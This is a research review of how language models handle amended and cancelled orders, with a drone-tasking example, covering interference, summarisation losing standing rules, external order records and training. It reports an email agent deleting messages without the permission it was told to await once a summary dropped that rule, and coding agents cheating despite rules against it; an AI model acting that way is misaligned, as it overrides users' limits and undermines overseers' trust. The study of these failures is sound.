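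GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 solved 72%, 84% and 56% of 50 software tasks from a single message and none after six changes, but these zeros are misleading. Agents were limited to 100 tool calls per turn, and several ran out. They used almost all their calls to search the code, and fewer than 4 in 100 to run or edit it. An agent that runs out of calls delivers no working fix, even if it knows what the user wants. The other six agents lost 0 to 18 points. GPT 5.2 fell from 80% to 62% and Kimi K2.6 from 86% to 72%, but GPT 5.5 fell only from 86% to 80%, a difference of three tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2, which had a limit of 200 calls, scored 76% both times.

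Each message in these conversations makes one change, but a real fragmentary order can amend several paragraphs at once. The simulated user also never corrects the model's mistakes, as was the case in Laban and colleagues' experiment.

### Repeated updates to the same item

A commander may also change one detail repeatedly, such as by moving the drone from bridge to bridge all afternoon. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older values disturb recall of the latest one. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapted the standard psychological test for this to language models. The model reads a stream of updates, such as a patient's blood pressure readings of 120, 128 and 125, and then has to give the latest value. The main version tracked 46 items at once, each updated between 3 and 400 times, with the updates in mixed order.

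Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates n:

accuracy ≈ a − b × log₂ n

The values of a and b differ between models, and accuracy falls by b percentage points each time the number of updates doubles. Going from 4 updates to 8 therefore lowers accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models. At first, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one. With more updates, they came from further back, and eventually some models gave values that had never appeared.

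Telling the models to forget all earlier updates to an item raised accuracy by less than ten points at 100 updates, and errors then clustered around the values just before the instruction. It worked better to insert a fake exchange in which a user asked for all the current values, an assistant answered, and the user started a new task. With this exchange, Gemini Flash 2.0 did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. However, the exchange also makes the model discount everything before it, which would be dangerous if that included the river ban.

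Longer values made the test much harder. With 20 updates per item, every model's score fell below 40% when each value grew from one word to ten. Wang and Sun made these longer values by stringing unrelated words together. Orders are usually longer than one word too, but their words form a meaningful sentence.

More updates also mean more text, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length and varied how many of the 46 items the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two items, but its accuracy was below 5% when it had to report all 46. Length therefore can't be the only cause of errors, but this test didn't vary the number of updates. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *When Context Changes* by replacing the updates with unrelated lines. The small model Qwen2.5-7B stayed nearly perfect with the unrelated lines,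 but with updates at the same lengths it made 333 errors, and in 331 of these it gave an old value of the right item. Extra text did little harm alone but made the effect of the updates worse.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) reports a replication in which 39 models were asked for either the first or the latest of up to 300 values. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% to 3%. On the first value it fell only to 25%, so the models recalled the original better than its replacement. The average hides large differences between models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 ranked first on original values and 35th on latest ones, while Claude 4.5 Opus did almost equally well on both. Size explained only 6% of the variation between models on the latest value, a weaker link than Wang and Sun had found. *Compress and Forget* (2026) reports that quantisation, which stores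 a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, strengthens the interference. This matters if the model has to run on a small computer aboard the drone.

Newer models largely avoid the simplest form of the problem. When Guo and colleagues gave one item 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

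### Why old values win

A language model may still represent the current value internally when it answers with an old one. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the current value from Qwen2.5-7B's internal state. When the model answered with an old value, the classifier assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8%. With shuffled labels, the figure was at most 6.4%.

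They explain the wrong choice with a simplified model of attention. Each value in the text gets a score, and a value's chance of selection is proportional to the exponential of its score. If the current value has score c and each of k old values has score o, then

P(current) = eᶜ / (eᶜ + k × eᵒ)

With equal scores and four old values, the model picks the current value one time in five. To pick it at least half the time, the current value's score c must exceed the old values' score o by at least ln k, where k is the number of old values. That lead is about 1.4 for four old values and 4.2 for 64, and it grows by 0.69 each time k doubles. This could be why Wang and Sun's models lost a similar number of points with each doubling, though real models have many layers of attention and the scores of old values vary.

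Shifting attention towards the current value corrected 395 of the 467 errors in which Llama-3.1-8B gave an old value, so attention is at least part of the cause. This method is hard to use as a fix because a program must first work out which value is current.

Mentioning an old value late in the dialogue can also lead a model to use it again. Guo and colleagues took a remark that a preference was no longer current and moved it closer to the final question, changing nothing else. Qwen2.5-7B went from answering with the old value 14.8% of the time to 36.7%, while GPT-4o never did so in either position. A late reminder that the drone is no longer watching Bridge A could therefore make a small model more likely to answer that the drone still is.

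### Changes that depend on earlier changes

Frontier models still fail when they work through a long chain of changes. Guo and colleagues wrote warehouse and software-release logs with 16 slots and 2,048 operations, many of which rearranged the contents of two to four slots. The model had to identify what one slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 18 of 40, and in nine others it reached its output limit without answering. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt listed the final contents.

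Guo and colleagues treat these failures as part of the same problem, but ordinary slips in a long calculation could produce them too. In one failed case, Opus traced 210 moves correctly from the end of the log back to operation 514 and then misread one. A complete trace at that rate would take about 280 moves. If a model gets each move right 99.8% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a correct trace is

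0.998²⁸⁰ ≈ 0.57

When Opus gave an answer, it was right 58% of the time. All 13 of its wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier, but only 16 items moved through the slots, so most wrong answers would do that anyway.

In a smaller test, some operations were pending until a later line confirmed or cancelled them, like a warning order that takes effect only on confirmation. Opus answered 12 of 17 cases correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when each operation's effect appeared where it happened. The sample is too small to be sure that the delay caused the difference.

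Guo and colleagues also tested a task more like a mission, in which models made choices under changing constraints. Each of 24 purchasing or scheduling scenarios contained up to 96 instructions, and the latest constraints left one best choice. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 made that choice on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. The remaining outputs were unusable, for example because they were cut off, and none gave a readable wrong choice. A strong model that has the full text may therefore be able to handle a few dozen clear amendments.

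### Answering from short notes

When the context window is nearly full, the software often has a model summarise the dialogue and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information left out of the summary no longer reaches the model, even if the software stores the full history.

*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) measured how relying on short notes affects a model's answers about facts that change. The test used 78 questions about real conversations, such as where a person called Rachel had moved. In one version, the model read all the sessions before answering. In the other, it read one session at a time, rewrote its notes after each, and answered from the notes alone. The notes could hold 300 characters, or about 50 words.

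| Model | Full text | Short notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 answered 13 questions correctly only when it had the full text, and one only when it had the notes. In most errors, the notes had lost the fact or still held the old version. When asked about Rachel, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. A tasking dialogue could fail in either way. If the notes omit message 1 of the surveillance flight, the drone either has no bridge to watch or goes back to Bridge A.

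Fifty words is very little, so Patel tested whether longer notes would help. With GPT-4.1-mini and 25 of the questions, accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the conversation grew from about 2 sessions to 48. It stayed at 28% when the notes could grow in proportion, to about 7,150 characters. The longer notes corrected four answers but made four others wrong.

Twenty-five questions are too few to establish Patel's conclusion that more memory does not close the gap. With four answers changing in each direction, the margin of error is roughly 20 points, so the test could have missed a useful gain. The added sessions were also unrelated material, so they increased the amount of text but not the number of updates. Without a run on the full text of the long conversations, it is unclear how much of the fall came from the notes.

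Training helped a little. Patel trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 2,000 artificial conversations and rewarded it for answering with the current value. Its average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97 out of 1, at which point the conversations were too easy to teach it more. Most of that skill did not carry over to real conversations, where its score on the 78 questions rose from 9.0% to 16.7% (from 7 correct answers to 13). Patel ran the training only once and has not established that this gain is statistically significant.

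### Standing orders that a summary leaves out

Summaries can also drop rules that never changed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the software summarised the dialogue. Afterwards, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 of them.

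The summary lost the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the rule survived (8%). When the user's next message restated the rule, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, possibly because some summaries had recast the job as deleting emails. The agent may also have taken "continue" as permission, and the experiment did not test the same message without a summary.

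Wang and colleagues planted 15 rules in dialogues of about 100,000 tokens. On average, only 17% survived summarisation. Rules near the end usually survived more often than rules at the start, where a base order would be. In one type of dialogue, the best methods kept about 90% of the rules when they summarised 10,000 tokens, and far fewer at 100,000. Calling a rule important helped some methods keep it, in one case raising survival from 24.4% to 38.3%.

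The 17% is probably too pessimistic for a single mission. The researchers made the chat dialogues by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a rule from the first could easily look irrelevant by the end. They also tested 126 rules that occurred naturally in coding tasks, and the best method kept 28.6% of them.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that stronger models keep more of the rules they were given when they summarize their work. Agents worked on long programming tasks under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the instructions for writing the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

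Each new summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely returns. On average across the models, 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The losses slowed over time. The first summary kept 69% of the rules and the tenth still had about 36%, whereas under 3% would have remained by then if each summary had kept only 69% of the rules in the one before. This may be because some rules are easier to retain or some models retain rules better, so a rule that survives the first summary is more likely to survive the next.

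Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of users' constraints. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the build requirements from its own files, but a ban usually exists only in the dialogue.

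Ordinary performance scores may not reveal that a summary has dropped a rule. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had the largest context windows of the models that summarised regularly, and summarising more often made no measurable difference to their task scores. The cheating that Salle and colleagues observed began before the first summary, so the missing rules did not start it. But a drone could watch Bridge C and Road B and report every contact correctly from a summary that omits the ban on crossing the river. Nothing would look wrong until the drone crossed for a better view of the bridge.

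## Keeping a record of current orders outside the model

If a summary leaves out the ban on crossing the river, the model has no other copy to consult. Developers can avoid this by using ordinary software outside the model to keep an order record, a structured list of every order and its status. The software updates the list whenever the commander changes an order, and it gives the model a fresh copy of the orders in force. The model no longer has to work out which orders are in force from a long dialogue, but something else must do so correctly.

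### Booking systems and military formats

Booking systems have long kept similar records through dialogue state tracking. A program fills in a form with a slot for each detail it needs, such as a hotel's price range, and updates the form after every message. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) released about 10,000 written conversations between people, labelled with the state of the form, for training and testing such programs. A fixed set of slots suits a hotel booking, but a commander can give an order that has no slot, such as an order to stay south of the river until a convoy has passed.

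Military staffs also exchange orders in formats that software can read. An air tasking order lists a day's flights, with the call sign, aircraft type and kind of mission for each. Its standard format has had a version in XML, which labels each field, since 2004. C2SIM is a newer standard for passing orders and reports between command systems, simulations and robotic vehicles. With formats like these, a program can use a call sign to find the flight that an amendment concerns, without interpreting a sentence. They are less helpful when a commander gives an order such as "Cancel my last" by radio.

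### From a message to a checked action

An order record for a tasking dialogue works in seven steps.

1. The software reads the commander's message as a change, such as an addition, an amendment or a cancellation. A language model usually does this part, because commanders write in ordinary sentences.
2. It identifies the earlier order that the change concerns.
3. It turns that order's entry into a tombstone, which keeps the superseded order visible but marks it as no longer binding.
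4. It produces the compiled orders, a fresh list of only the orders in force.
5. It gives the model this list in place of the old messages.
6. When the model proposes an action, a program checks it against the record before anything happens.
7. The software reads the change back to the commander, who can correct a mistake.

The table shows the record for the surveillance flight after all four messages.

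| Entry | Order | Came from | Status after message 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch Bridge A | Base order | Tombstone, replaced by entry 6 |
| 2 | Watch Road B | Base order | In force |
| 3 | Stay above 300 metres everywhere | Base order | In force again |
| 4 | Report every 15 minutes | Base order | Tombstone, replaced by entry 7 |
| 5 | Do not cross the river | Base order | In force |
| 6 | Watch Bridge C | Message 1 | In force |
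| 7 | Report only on contact | Message 2 | In force |
| 8 | Stay above 300 metres, except north of Road B | Message 3 | Tombstone, cancelled by message 4 |

The model receives only entries 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. Neither Bridge A nor the 15-minute schedule appears in them, so the model has no old order to copy. If it still proposes to descend to 200 metres north of the road, the program checks that altitude against entry 3, blocks the command and sends the model the order it would break. The commander receives a read-back such as "Low flight north of Road B cancelled. Minimum altitude is 300 metres everywhere."

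The check needs a separate test for each order. An altimeter reading shows whether the drone is above 300 metres. Deciding whether a parked van counts as a contact takes judgement, so a program cannot easily check entry 7.

Tombstones are useful because a later message may bring an old order back. In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) built a record for AI agents in which each entry links to the one it replaced. In one example, the user raises a client's budget from $30,000 to $50,000, then retracts the increase a week later as an error. The program follows the link back to $30,000. In their tests, this method recovered the earlier value every time, while a memory that overwrites old entries never did.

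Message 4 works the same way. Entry 8 links to entry 3, so cancelling the exception restores the full altitude rule. But the program always restores the previous version, so cancelling message 1 would send the drone back to Bridge A even if the commander wanted it to watch no bridge. The read-back therefore has to list any orders that have come back into force.

Qin and Lu's record can also store unresolved conflicts. If two messages name different meeting rooms and neither clearly takes precedence, the program keeps both entries and marks the item as contested until a later message resolves it. An order record could handle the conflicting altitude orders from the brigade and the battalion the same way, and the software could then prompt for clarification on which one applies.

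The case for an order record assumes that the software reads each change correctly, that the record is current whenever the model receives it, and that the model obeys the orders it receives. If all three assumptions hold, both persistence failures and relapses should become rare.

### Reading each change correctly

*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory for coding assistants in which a language model extracts facts from the conversation, such as which database a service uses, and fixed rules decide which value is current. On 512 questions about simulated projects, GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.9% correctly from this record and 82.1% from the whole conversation. On projects that the researchers had not used during development, the gap narrowed to 88.2% against 83.3%. A stronger model would probably gain less, because it would make fewer mistakes with the whole conversation.

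The record failed on 47 of the 512 questions, and the fixed rules caused none of these failures. In 20 cases, the language model could not match the question to an entry, often because the question used different words. In 16, it had missed the first mention of a fact, and in four it had missed an update that the conversation stated only indirectly. For example, "build #812 reported by Jenkins" implied that the project now used a build service called Jenkins.

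Commanders can change orders just as indirectly. "Second platoon has eyes on Bridge C now" may be information, or it may mean the drone can leave. The failures to match a question apply less directly, because the drone's model receives the full list of compiled orders and does not have to search for one. But the software must do similar matching whenever a commander cancels an order in different words, for example by calling the 15-minute reports "the regular check-ins".

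When Qin and Lu measured this matching on one stream of facts, their extraction model created 346 entries for 239 distinct items because it gave the same item different names. Each duplicate could cause a relapse. For example, if the software files "bridge to watch" and "observation target" as separate items, a change to one leaves the other in force, and the compiled orders then contain both the old bridge and the new one.

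Their remedy compares item names. A program looks for an existing name with a similar meaning, and a language model then judges whether the two names refer to the same thing. This worked only when the model was given the names without the values. It merged 37 of 133 pairs that way, but only 2 of 135 when it was given both. An order record would probably have the same problem, because an amendment changes an order's content, which makes the two versions look unrelated.

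However, both of these memories treat each item as having one current value, so matching could not determine whether a new bridge replaces the old one or is added alongside it.

Software that sorts entries by date still needs to match entries about the same fact. According to *StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents' memories, sorting by date usually puts the newest version first but leaves the old one beside it, so the model reads two contradictory entries. Two setups that ranked the same entry first on every query still produced results at least 29.5 points apart when the model read all the returned entries without their dates. Removing the old entry solves this only if the software recognises that both entries concern the same fact and has read them in the right order.

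Military messages are particularly hard to put in sequence. Qin and Lu's program treats the last message to arrive as the newest, which would have put a cancelled limit back in force in the case of USS Liberty. The software should instead use the date and time in the message's heading and have a separate field for orders that take effect later.

The record also needs rules about who can change it. Islam and colleagues rank sources by trust and never let the assistant's own messages set or change a value. On questions where a less trusted source had contradicted the user, using the record gave 62 correct answers out of 67, compared with 31 using the whole conversation. They wrote the test to match their ranking, so it shows that the rules work but not that the ranking is right. A drone's record needs at least the rule about the assistant's messages, because otherwise a mistaken report such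 as "Now watching Bridge A" could enter the record as an order.

Islam and colleagues' software also discards any extracted value that does not occur in the message, which stops the language model from inventing facts. This check would keep a bridge that nobody mentioned out of an order record. But it would not catch a misreading of "Do not go back to Bridge A", because the bridge's name is in the message, and it would not help with "Cancel my last", which contains no value to look for.

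### Keeping the record current

Zhu and Yuan tested what happens when a record is out of date. In five scenarios, the user withdrew or changed a rule, and seven models then answered a request. In one scenario, every answer had to end with the word END, and the user changed that word to DONE. The table shows how often the models still followed the old rule.

| What the model received | Answers that followed the old rule |
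|---|---|
| The dialogue only | 1 of 35 (2.9%) |
| The dialogue and an outdated reminder | 26 of 35 (74.3%) |
| The dialogue and an updated reminder | 0 of 35 |

The user's change was in the dialogue every time, and the models almost always followed it until a reminder contradicted it. Models evidently give more weight to a reminder that lists the active rules than to the user's earlier message. This is useful when the reminder is right. In a separate test with rules that never changed, putting the active rules at the start of each turn recovered 62% of the compliance the models had lost and added about 13% more text.

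These figures give a rough idea of how reliable a record has to be. Suppose it is out of date on a share q of occasions, and models behave as they did in this test. They would then follow a superseded rule on 0.743q of all occasions, which is below the 2.9% for the dialogue alone only if

q < 0.029 / 0.743 ≈ 0.04

A record that is out of date more than about 4% of the time would therefore cause more relapses than it prevents. The 2.9% comes from a single answer, so the true threshold could be several times higher or lower. A record that is out of date more often than the threshold might still be worth keeping if it prevents enough persistence failures.

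A correct record doesn't help if the model works from an old copy. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave models six short notes from earlier work and let them look up the records behind only two. One note banned a discount, but a newer record had lifted the ban. In the main experiment, six models looked up the record behind that note about one time in five, and 116 of 150 decisions followed the outdated ban. When the software used one of the two look-ups to fetch the newer record, 145 of 150 decisions agreed with it.

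The models therefore used the current record well once they saw it, but rarely chose to look it up. Adding the date of the latest source record to every note did not clearly change what they looked up. A sentence telling them to prefer notes that set a limit on an action they were considering worked much better. In a later experiment, it raised the share of decisions that agreed with the newer record by 89.3 percentage points. With four look-ups instead of two, the models usually checked the ban without this advice.

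A drone's software can avoid the problem, and search errors too, by sending all the compiled orders with every request, since the orders in force for one flight fit on a page. *STALE* (2026) describes a memory system that had stored a user's new address in Austin and related details. When the user asked about neighbourhood services in Seattle, the system ranked an old Seattle entry first and the best Austin entry tenth. Similarly, a search prompted by a question about Bridge A could return the cancelled order to watch the bridge.

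### Whether the model obeys the orders it receives

Zhu tested an order record on the Python tasks described earlier, in which the user asks for several helper functions and then cancels one. The model was again Qwen3-8B. Zhu ran each method 402 times across 67 tasks, with the same limit of 4,000 tokens and three attempts per run.

| Method | Share of programs with the cancelled function |
|---|---|
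| The model retries after errors, but the checker does not know about cancellations | 0.250 |
| The checker uses the record and reports violations back to the model | 0.025 |
| The model receives compiled orders | 0.000 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the checker see the cancellations. In matched runs, compiling the orders in advance reduced relapse by only a further 1.2 percentage points, and choosing a remedy for each kind of error brought no measurable improvement beyond that. Compiling is still useful for a drone, because the model is less likely to propose the wrong action and so spends less time on retries. The software can also refuse to send a command that fails the check, whereas Zhu's checker only asked the model to try again.

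The absence of relapses is less surprising than it looks, because the compiled orders never mentioned the cancelled function and the model would have had to invent one with exactly that name. The result shows that removing an order from the text prevents relapse, but it does not show how well the model obeys a cancellation that appears in the text. The dialogues also followed a script with known changes, so the experiment did not test whether software can work out the changes from a commander's message. Varshney and Yadav found that even a perfect record did not reduce relapse into old formatting rules in another small model.

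In a second experiment, Zhu left the dialogue as it was and added one sentence. The rates here include only programs that the checker could read.

| What the model received | Relapse rate |
|---|---|
| The dialogue alone | 0.135 |
| The dialogue and an irrelevant note about document numbering | 0.140 |
| The dialogue and a note that the requirement was cancelled | 0.087 |
| The dialogue and a note on what to write instead | 0.047 |
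| Compiled orders | 0.000 |

The irrelevant note was about as long as the cancellation note, so the reduction from 0.135 to 0.087 probably comes from what the cancellation note says rather than from the extra text. The evidence for this is moderate. In one planned test, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 4.1%, or 8.3% after correcting for two comparisons.

The more effective note said that the function was no longer needed and told the model to define no helper functions except those still required. For the drone, the cancellation note would be "The 15-minute reports are cancelled", and the more effective note would add "Send a report only on contact."

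Compiled orders had drawbacks that the notes mostly avoided. In the first experiment, they used 398 more tokens per task. In the second, they lowered the average task score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the notes lowered it by at most 0.013. The checker could not read 6.0% of the programs written from compiled orders, compared with 0.2% of those written from the dialogue alone. Even if every unreadable program counted as a relapse, compiled orders would still have done about 7.5 percentage points better than the dialogue alone.

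An unreadable command could be a serious fault in a drone. The autopilot would need a safe default, such as holding its position at a permitted altitude, and the software would have to ask the model again. This problem may be much worse with some models. With compiled orders, Kimi K2.7 Code returned nothing in 20% of the runs in a trial, even with a higher output limit, so Zhu could not use its results. Kimi and Qwen3-Max never relapsed on this simple task when they worked from the dialogue, so there were no relapses for a record to remove.

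Strong models can still gain from a record when the commander replaces the whole task. Tack and colleagues tested this with GPT 5.5 on 100 database questions. The model answered 65% correctly after two changes of task, and 75% when each later message ended with a perfect restatement of the current request. It answered 80% correctly when it received the whole question in a single message. Asking the model to list the relevant conditions before answering also helped, but generally less than the restatement did.

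The restatement recovered two thirds of the loss. The remaining gap is only five questions, which could be chance, but scores stayed below 80% in the other kinds of changing conversation too. Laban and colleagues found a larger gap when they repeated every detail at the end of a long conversation. In both experiments, the earlier messages remained in the context window. This is a reason to replace the old dialogue with compiled orders, as Zhu did, rather than add the orders at the end.

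Removing the old dialogue also removes information that is not an order, such as where the commander last saw a truck. Islam and colleagues tested their record on 210 questions about long everyday chats. Accuracy was only 41.0% with the record alone, compared with 74.8% with the full text, because many questions were about details that the record was not designed to store.

Searching the old messages and adding the five most relevant ones to the record brought the score back to 74.8%, with about 1% of the text. But in the coding test, the same method gave the model at least one outdated or untrusted value on 193 of 512 questions. Searching only when the record had no answer reduced this to 16 questions, with almost the same accuracy. Accuracy was lower on the everyday chats, at 70.5%.

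A drone's software could keep orders and observations in separate lists. If a commander reported a truck and gave an order in the same message, the software would then give the model the sighting without the order. Someone still has to separate orders from observations, and "The truck is dangerous near the bridge" could belong in either list.

### Who writes the record

An order record moves the risk of error from the model that directs the drone to the person or program that writes the record. If the entry for Bridge C is missing, even a model that follows the record perfectly will not watch Bridge C. The mistake also lasts longer than an error in one answer, because the software repeats it in every new list until someone corrects it.

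Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software misreads 4% of changes and that these errors are independent. After 20 changes, the chance that at least one error has entered the record is

1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56

If the commander catches nine out of ten errors in the read-back, the rate of uncaught errors falls to 0.4% per change, and the chance of at least one over 20 changes falls to about 8%. Halving the software's misreadings to 2% per change would still leave a 33% chance, so a read-back can prevent more errors than a modest improvement in the software's reading.

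Who writes the record affects which errors are likely. A language model can process a message in seconds, but it may misread an indirect order or match it to the wrong entry. The drone's own model should not keep the record unchecked, particularly if it is small. A small model that Varshney and Yadav asked to keep its own record got it right 0.3% of the time. A staff officer understands the mission better, but may be busy with several other missions when the message arrives. People make errors in this work too, as when clerks misrouted the messages to USS Liberty.

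The commander could also enter the change directly in the record by choosing entry 1 from a list, pressing "replace" and typing "Watch Bridge C". The system then doesn't have to interpret a sentence or guess which order it concerns. However, this takes longer than speaking and requires a screen and a working data link, and the commander can still choose the wrong entry. A practical system might have the commander fill in this form when there is time, and otherwise have a language model fill it in from a radio message.

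A read-back should come from the record rather than from the memory of the model that carries out the orders, because Kruthof's models could restate constraints they were breaking. A read-back from the record at least shows the commander which orders the software will send to the model and use in its checks.

The read-back should also be short. A commander who has to approve all eight entries after every message may soon approve them without reading. A better read-back gives the change and its consequences, including any order that has lapsed or come back into force. For message 1, it could be "Bridge C replaces Bridge A. Road B continues." This would expose the most likely misreadings, such as adding the new bridge without removing the old one.

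If the software never receives a message, it produces no read-back for the commander to correct. A commander who expects a read-back can treat the absence of one as a warning. Numbering the changes lets the software notice the gap too. If change 3 arrives after change 1, the software can ask for change 2 and warn that the record may be incomplete.

The drone needs orders to follow while it waits for the commander's confirmation. The software can apply a new restriction at once and hold back a new permission until the commander confirms it. After message 4, the drone would climb above 300 metres immediately, since climbing breaks none of its orders. After message 3, it would stay high until the commander confirmed that low flight north of the road was allowed. This rule does not help with a change of target, as in message 1, because the drone may have to leave one bridge to watch the other.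 The commander would have to decide beforehand whether the drone should move at once or wait.

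## Training models to act on the current orders

An order record needs extra software around the model. The alternative is to train the model to work out which orders are in force and follow them on its own. Varshney and Yadav tried this with their chat conversations about changing format rules.

### Asking an untrained model to list the rules

The experiments began with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and 240 scripted conversations of four to eight turns, with at most three current rules at any time. Without additional training, the model followed 79% of the current rules and 11% of the withdrawn ones. It got every turn right in 27.5% of the conversations. Compliance with current rules fell from 89% on the first turn to 65% on the eighth.

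Having the model write down the current rules before each answer, a simple remedy, made all the results worse. The model followed 59% of the rules in force and 16% of the withdrawn ones, and it got every turn right in only 8.8% of the conversations. Its list was correct 0.3% of the time. The model left out rules, confused one type with another, invented rules from the subject of the conversation, and never listed any rule as withdrawn.

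The standard was strict because one wrong number made the whole list wrong. Larger models can probably do much better, as GPT 5.1 did when Tack and colleagues asked it to state the user's current request.

### Three stages of training

Varshney and Yadav then trained the model in three stages. A program generated the conversations, so it always had the correct list of rules and could check each answer without human help.

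1. The model learned from about 9,200 examples. Some were single requests with format rules, some asked for the list of current and withdrawn rules, and some supplied the correct list and asked for an answer that followed it. The example answers came from Llama itself, after the program had discarded those that broke a rule.
2. The model wrote its own lists and answers for new conversations. The program kept a turn only if the list was exactly right and the answer followed every current rule and no withdrawn one. It kept 9,920 of 11,243 turns, and the model trained on those. Relapse was the most common reason for rejecting a turn.
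3. The model went through preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same conversation, one marked as better. In most pairs, the worse answer followed a withdrawn rule and the better one passed every check. In up to 30% of pairs, the worse answer broke a current rule instead.

Preference training makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. The version they used, direct preference optimisation, minimises this loss for each pair:

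L = −log σ( β × [ log(P(better) / P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) / P₀(worse)) ] )

P is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, sets how strongly a change relative to the copy counts. At the start P equals P₀, so the bracket is zero. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the worse answer to the better one. The researchers also added a term that rewards the better answer directly. The stage used 931 pairs and took 17 minutes.

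### Stating the rules and following them

The main test had 300 conversations and 18 types of rule, six of which never appeared in training.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Every turn right | Withdrawn rules followed | Current rules followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.0% | 13.0% | 79.9% |
| Untrained, given a perfect list of current rules | 39.0% | 14.8% | 87.7% |
| After the first two stages | 32.7% | 24.6% | 85.3% |
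| After all three stages | 37.0% | 9.4% | 83.4% |

After two stages of training, the model could state the current rules but often disobeyed them. On familiar types of rule, its list of current rules was exactly right in 92% of turns, yet it followed 25.8% of the withdrawn rules, up from 11.0% before training. Wrong lists were too rare to explain all of these failures. Preference training then cut that share to 4.2% without making the lists more accurate, so the improvement came from the model acting on its list more reliably.

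The lists were much worse when the test included new types of rule, with only about half exactly right both before and after preference training. Patel's trained model similarly lost most of its skill when it moved from artificial conversations to real ones.

The rise in relapse is surprising because the examples in the second stage contained no detected relapses. Varshney and Yadav suggest that practice in following rules also makes a model more likely to follow withdrawn ones. Training on single requests, which contain no withdrawals, also raised relapse, from 13.0% to 16.4%, though a difference that small could be due to chance. Relapse did not rise in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it went from 23.0% to 22.0% after the first two stages and to 14.4% after the third.

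The control runs show which part of the preference training mattered.

| Pairs used in the third stage | Withdrawn rules followed | Current rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 85.3% |
| Full set, with better and worse swapped in half the pairs | 24.2% | 84.9% |
| Only pairs about breaking a current rule | 28.4% | 88.1% |
| Only pairs about relapse | 14.2% | 82.7% |
| Both kinds | 9.4% | 83.4% |

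The run with swapped labels did not change relapse, so extra training alone had no effect on it. Teaching the model to follow current rules again increased relapse. A developer who trains a drone's model only to follow standing orders could therefore make it worse at dropping cancelled ones.

The benefit over the untrained model is less certain. When the researchers repeated the Llama training with a different random seed, relapse fell from 12.4% to 9.7%, which could be chance. The reduction from the second stage to the third was large in every repetition, but part of it only undid damage from the earlier training. The fully trained model still made at least one mistake in 63% of the main test's conversations.

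The training also weakened general instruction following. On IFEval, a test of single requests, the share of prompts on which Llama followed every instruction fell from 72.5% to 66.0%. On Multi-IF, where rules accumulate and are never withdrawn, its third-turn score fell from 40.0% to 33.6%. The researchers had set a two-point limit on the IFEval loss before the run, and reported that the model exceeded it.

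Averaging the weights of the trained and untrained models recovered most of the loss. The averaged model scored 70.6% on IFEval and got every turn right in 41.3% of the main test's conversations, the best result of any version. But its relapse rate rose to 15.2%, slightly above the untrained model's. Mixing ordinary instructions into the training might avoid this trade-off, but Varshney and Yadav did not try it.

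### Does naming a withdrawn rule bring it back?

Listing the withdrawn rules alongside the current ones, under a "do not follow" heading, raised the untrained Llama's relapse from 14.8% to 38.0%. Varshney and Yadav conclude that any prominent mention of a withdrawn rule, even in an instruction not to follow it, prompts a model of this size to follow it. But Zhu's one-sentence cancellation note reduced relapse, although it also named what the user had withdrawn.

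The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | "Do not follow" list | Cancellation note |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Varshney and Yadav | Zhu |
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| Language | English | Chinese |
| What the user withdrew | Format rules, such as a ban on commas | A request for one empty helper function |
| Model's earlier answers in the dialogue | Yes | No |
| Wording | A list of every withdrawn rule, beside a list of current ones | One sentence saying that the requirement is revoked and to follow the latest ones |
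| Compared with | A list of current rules only | The dialogue alone |

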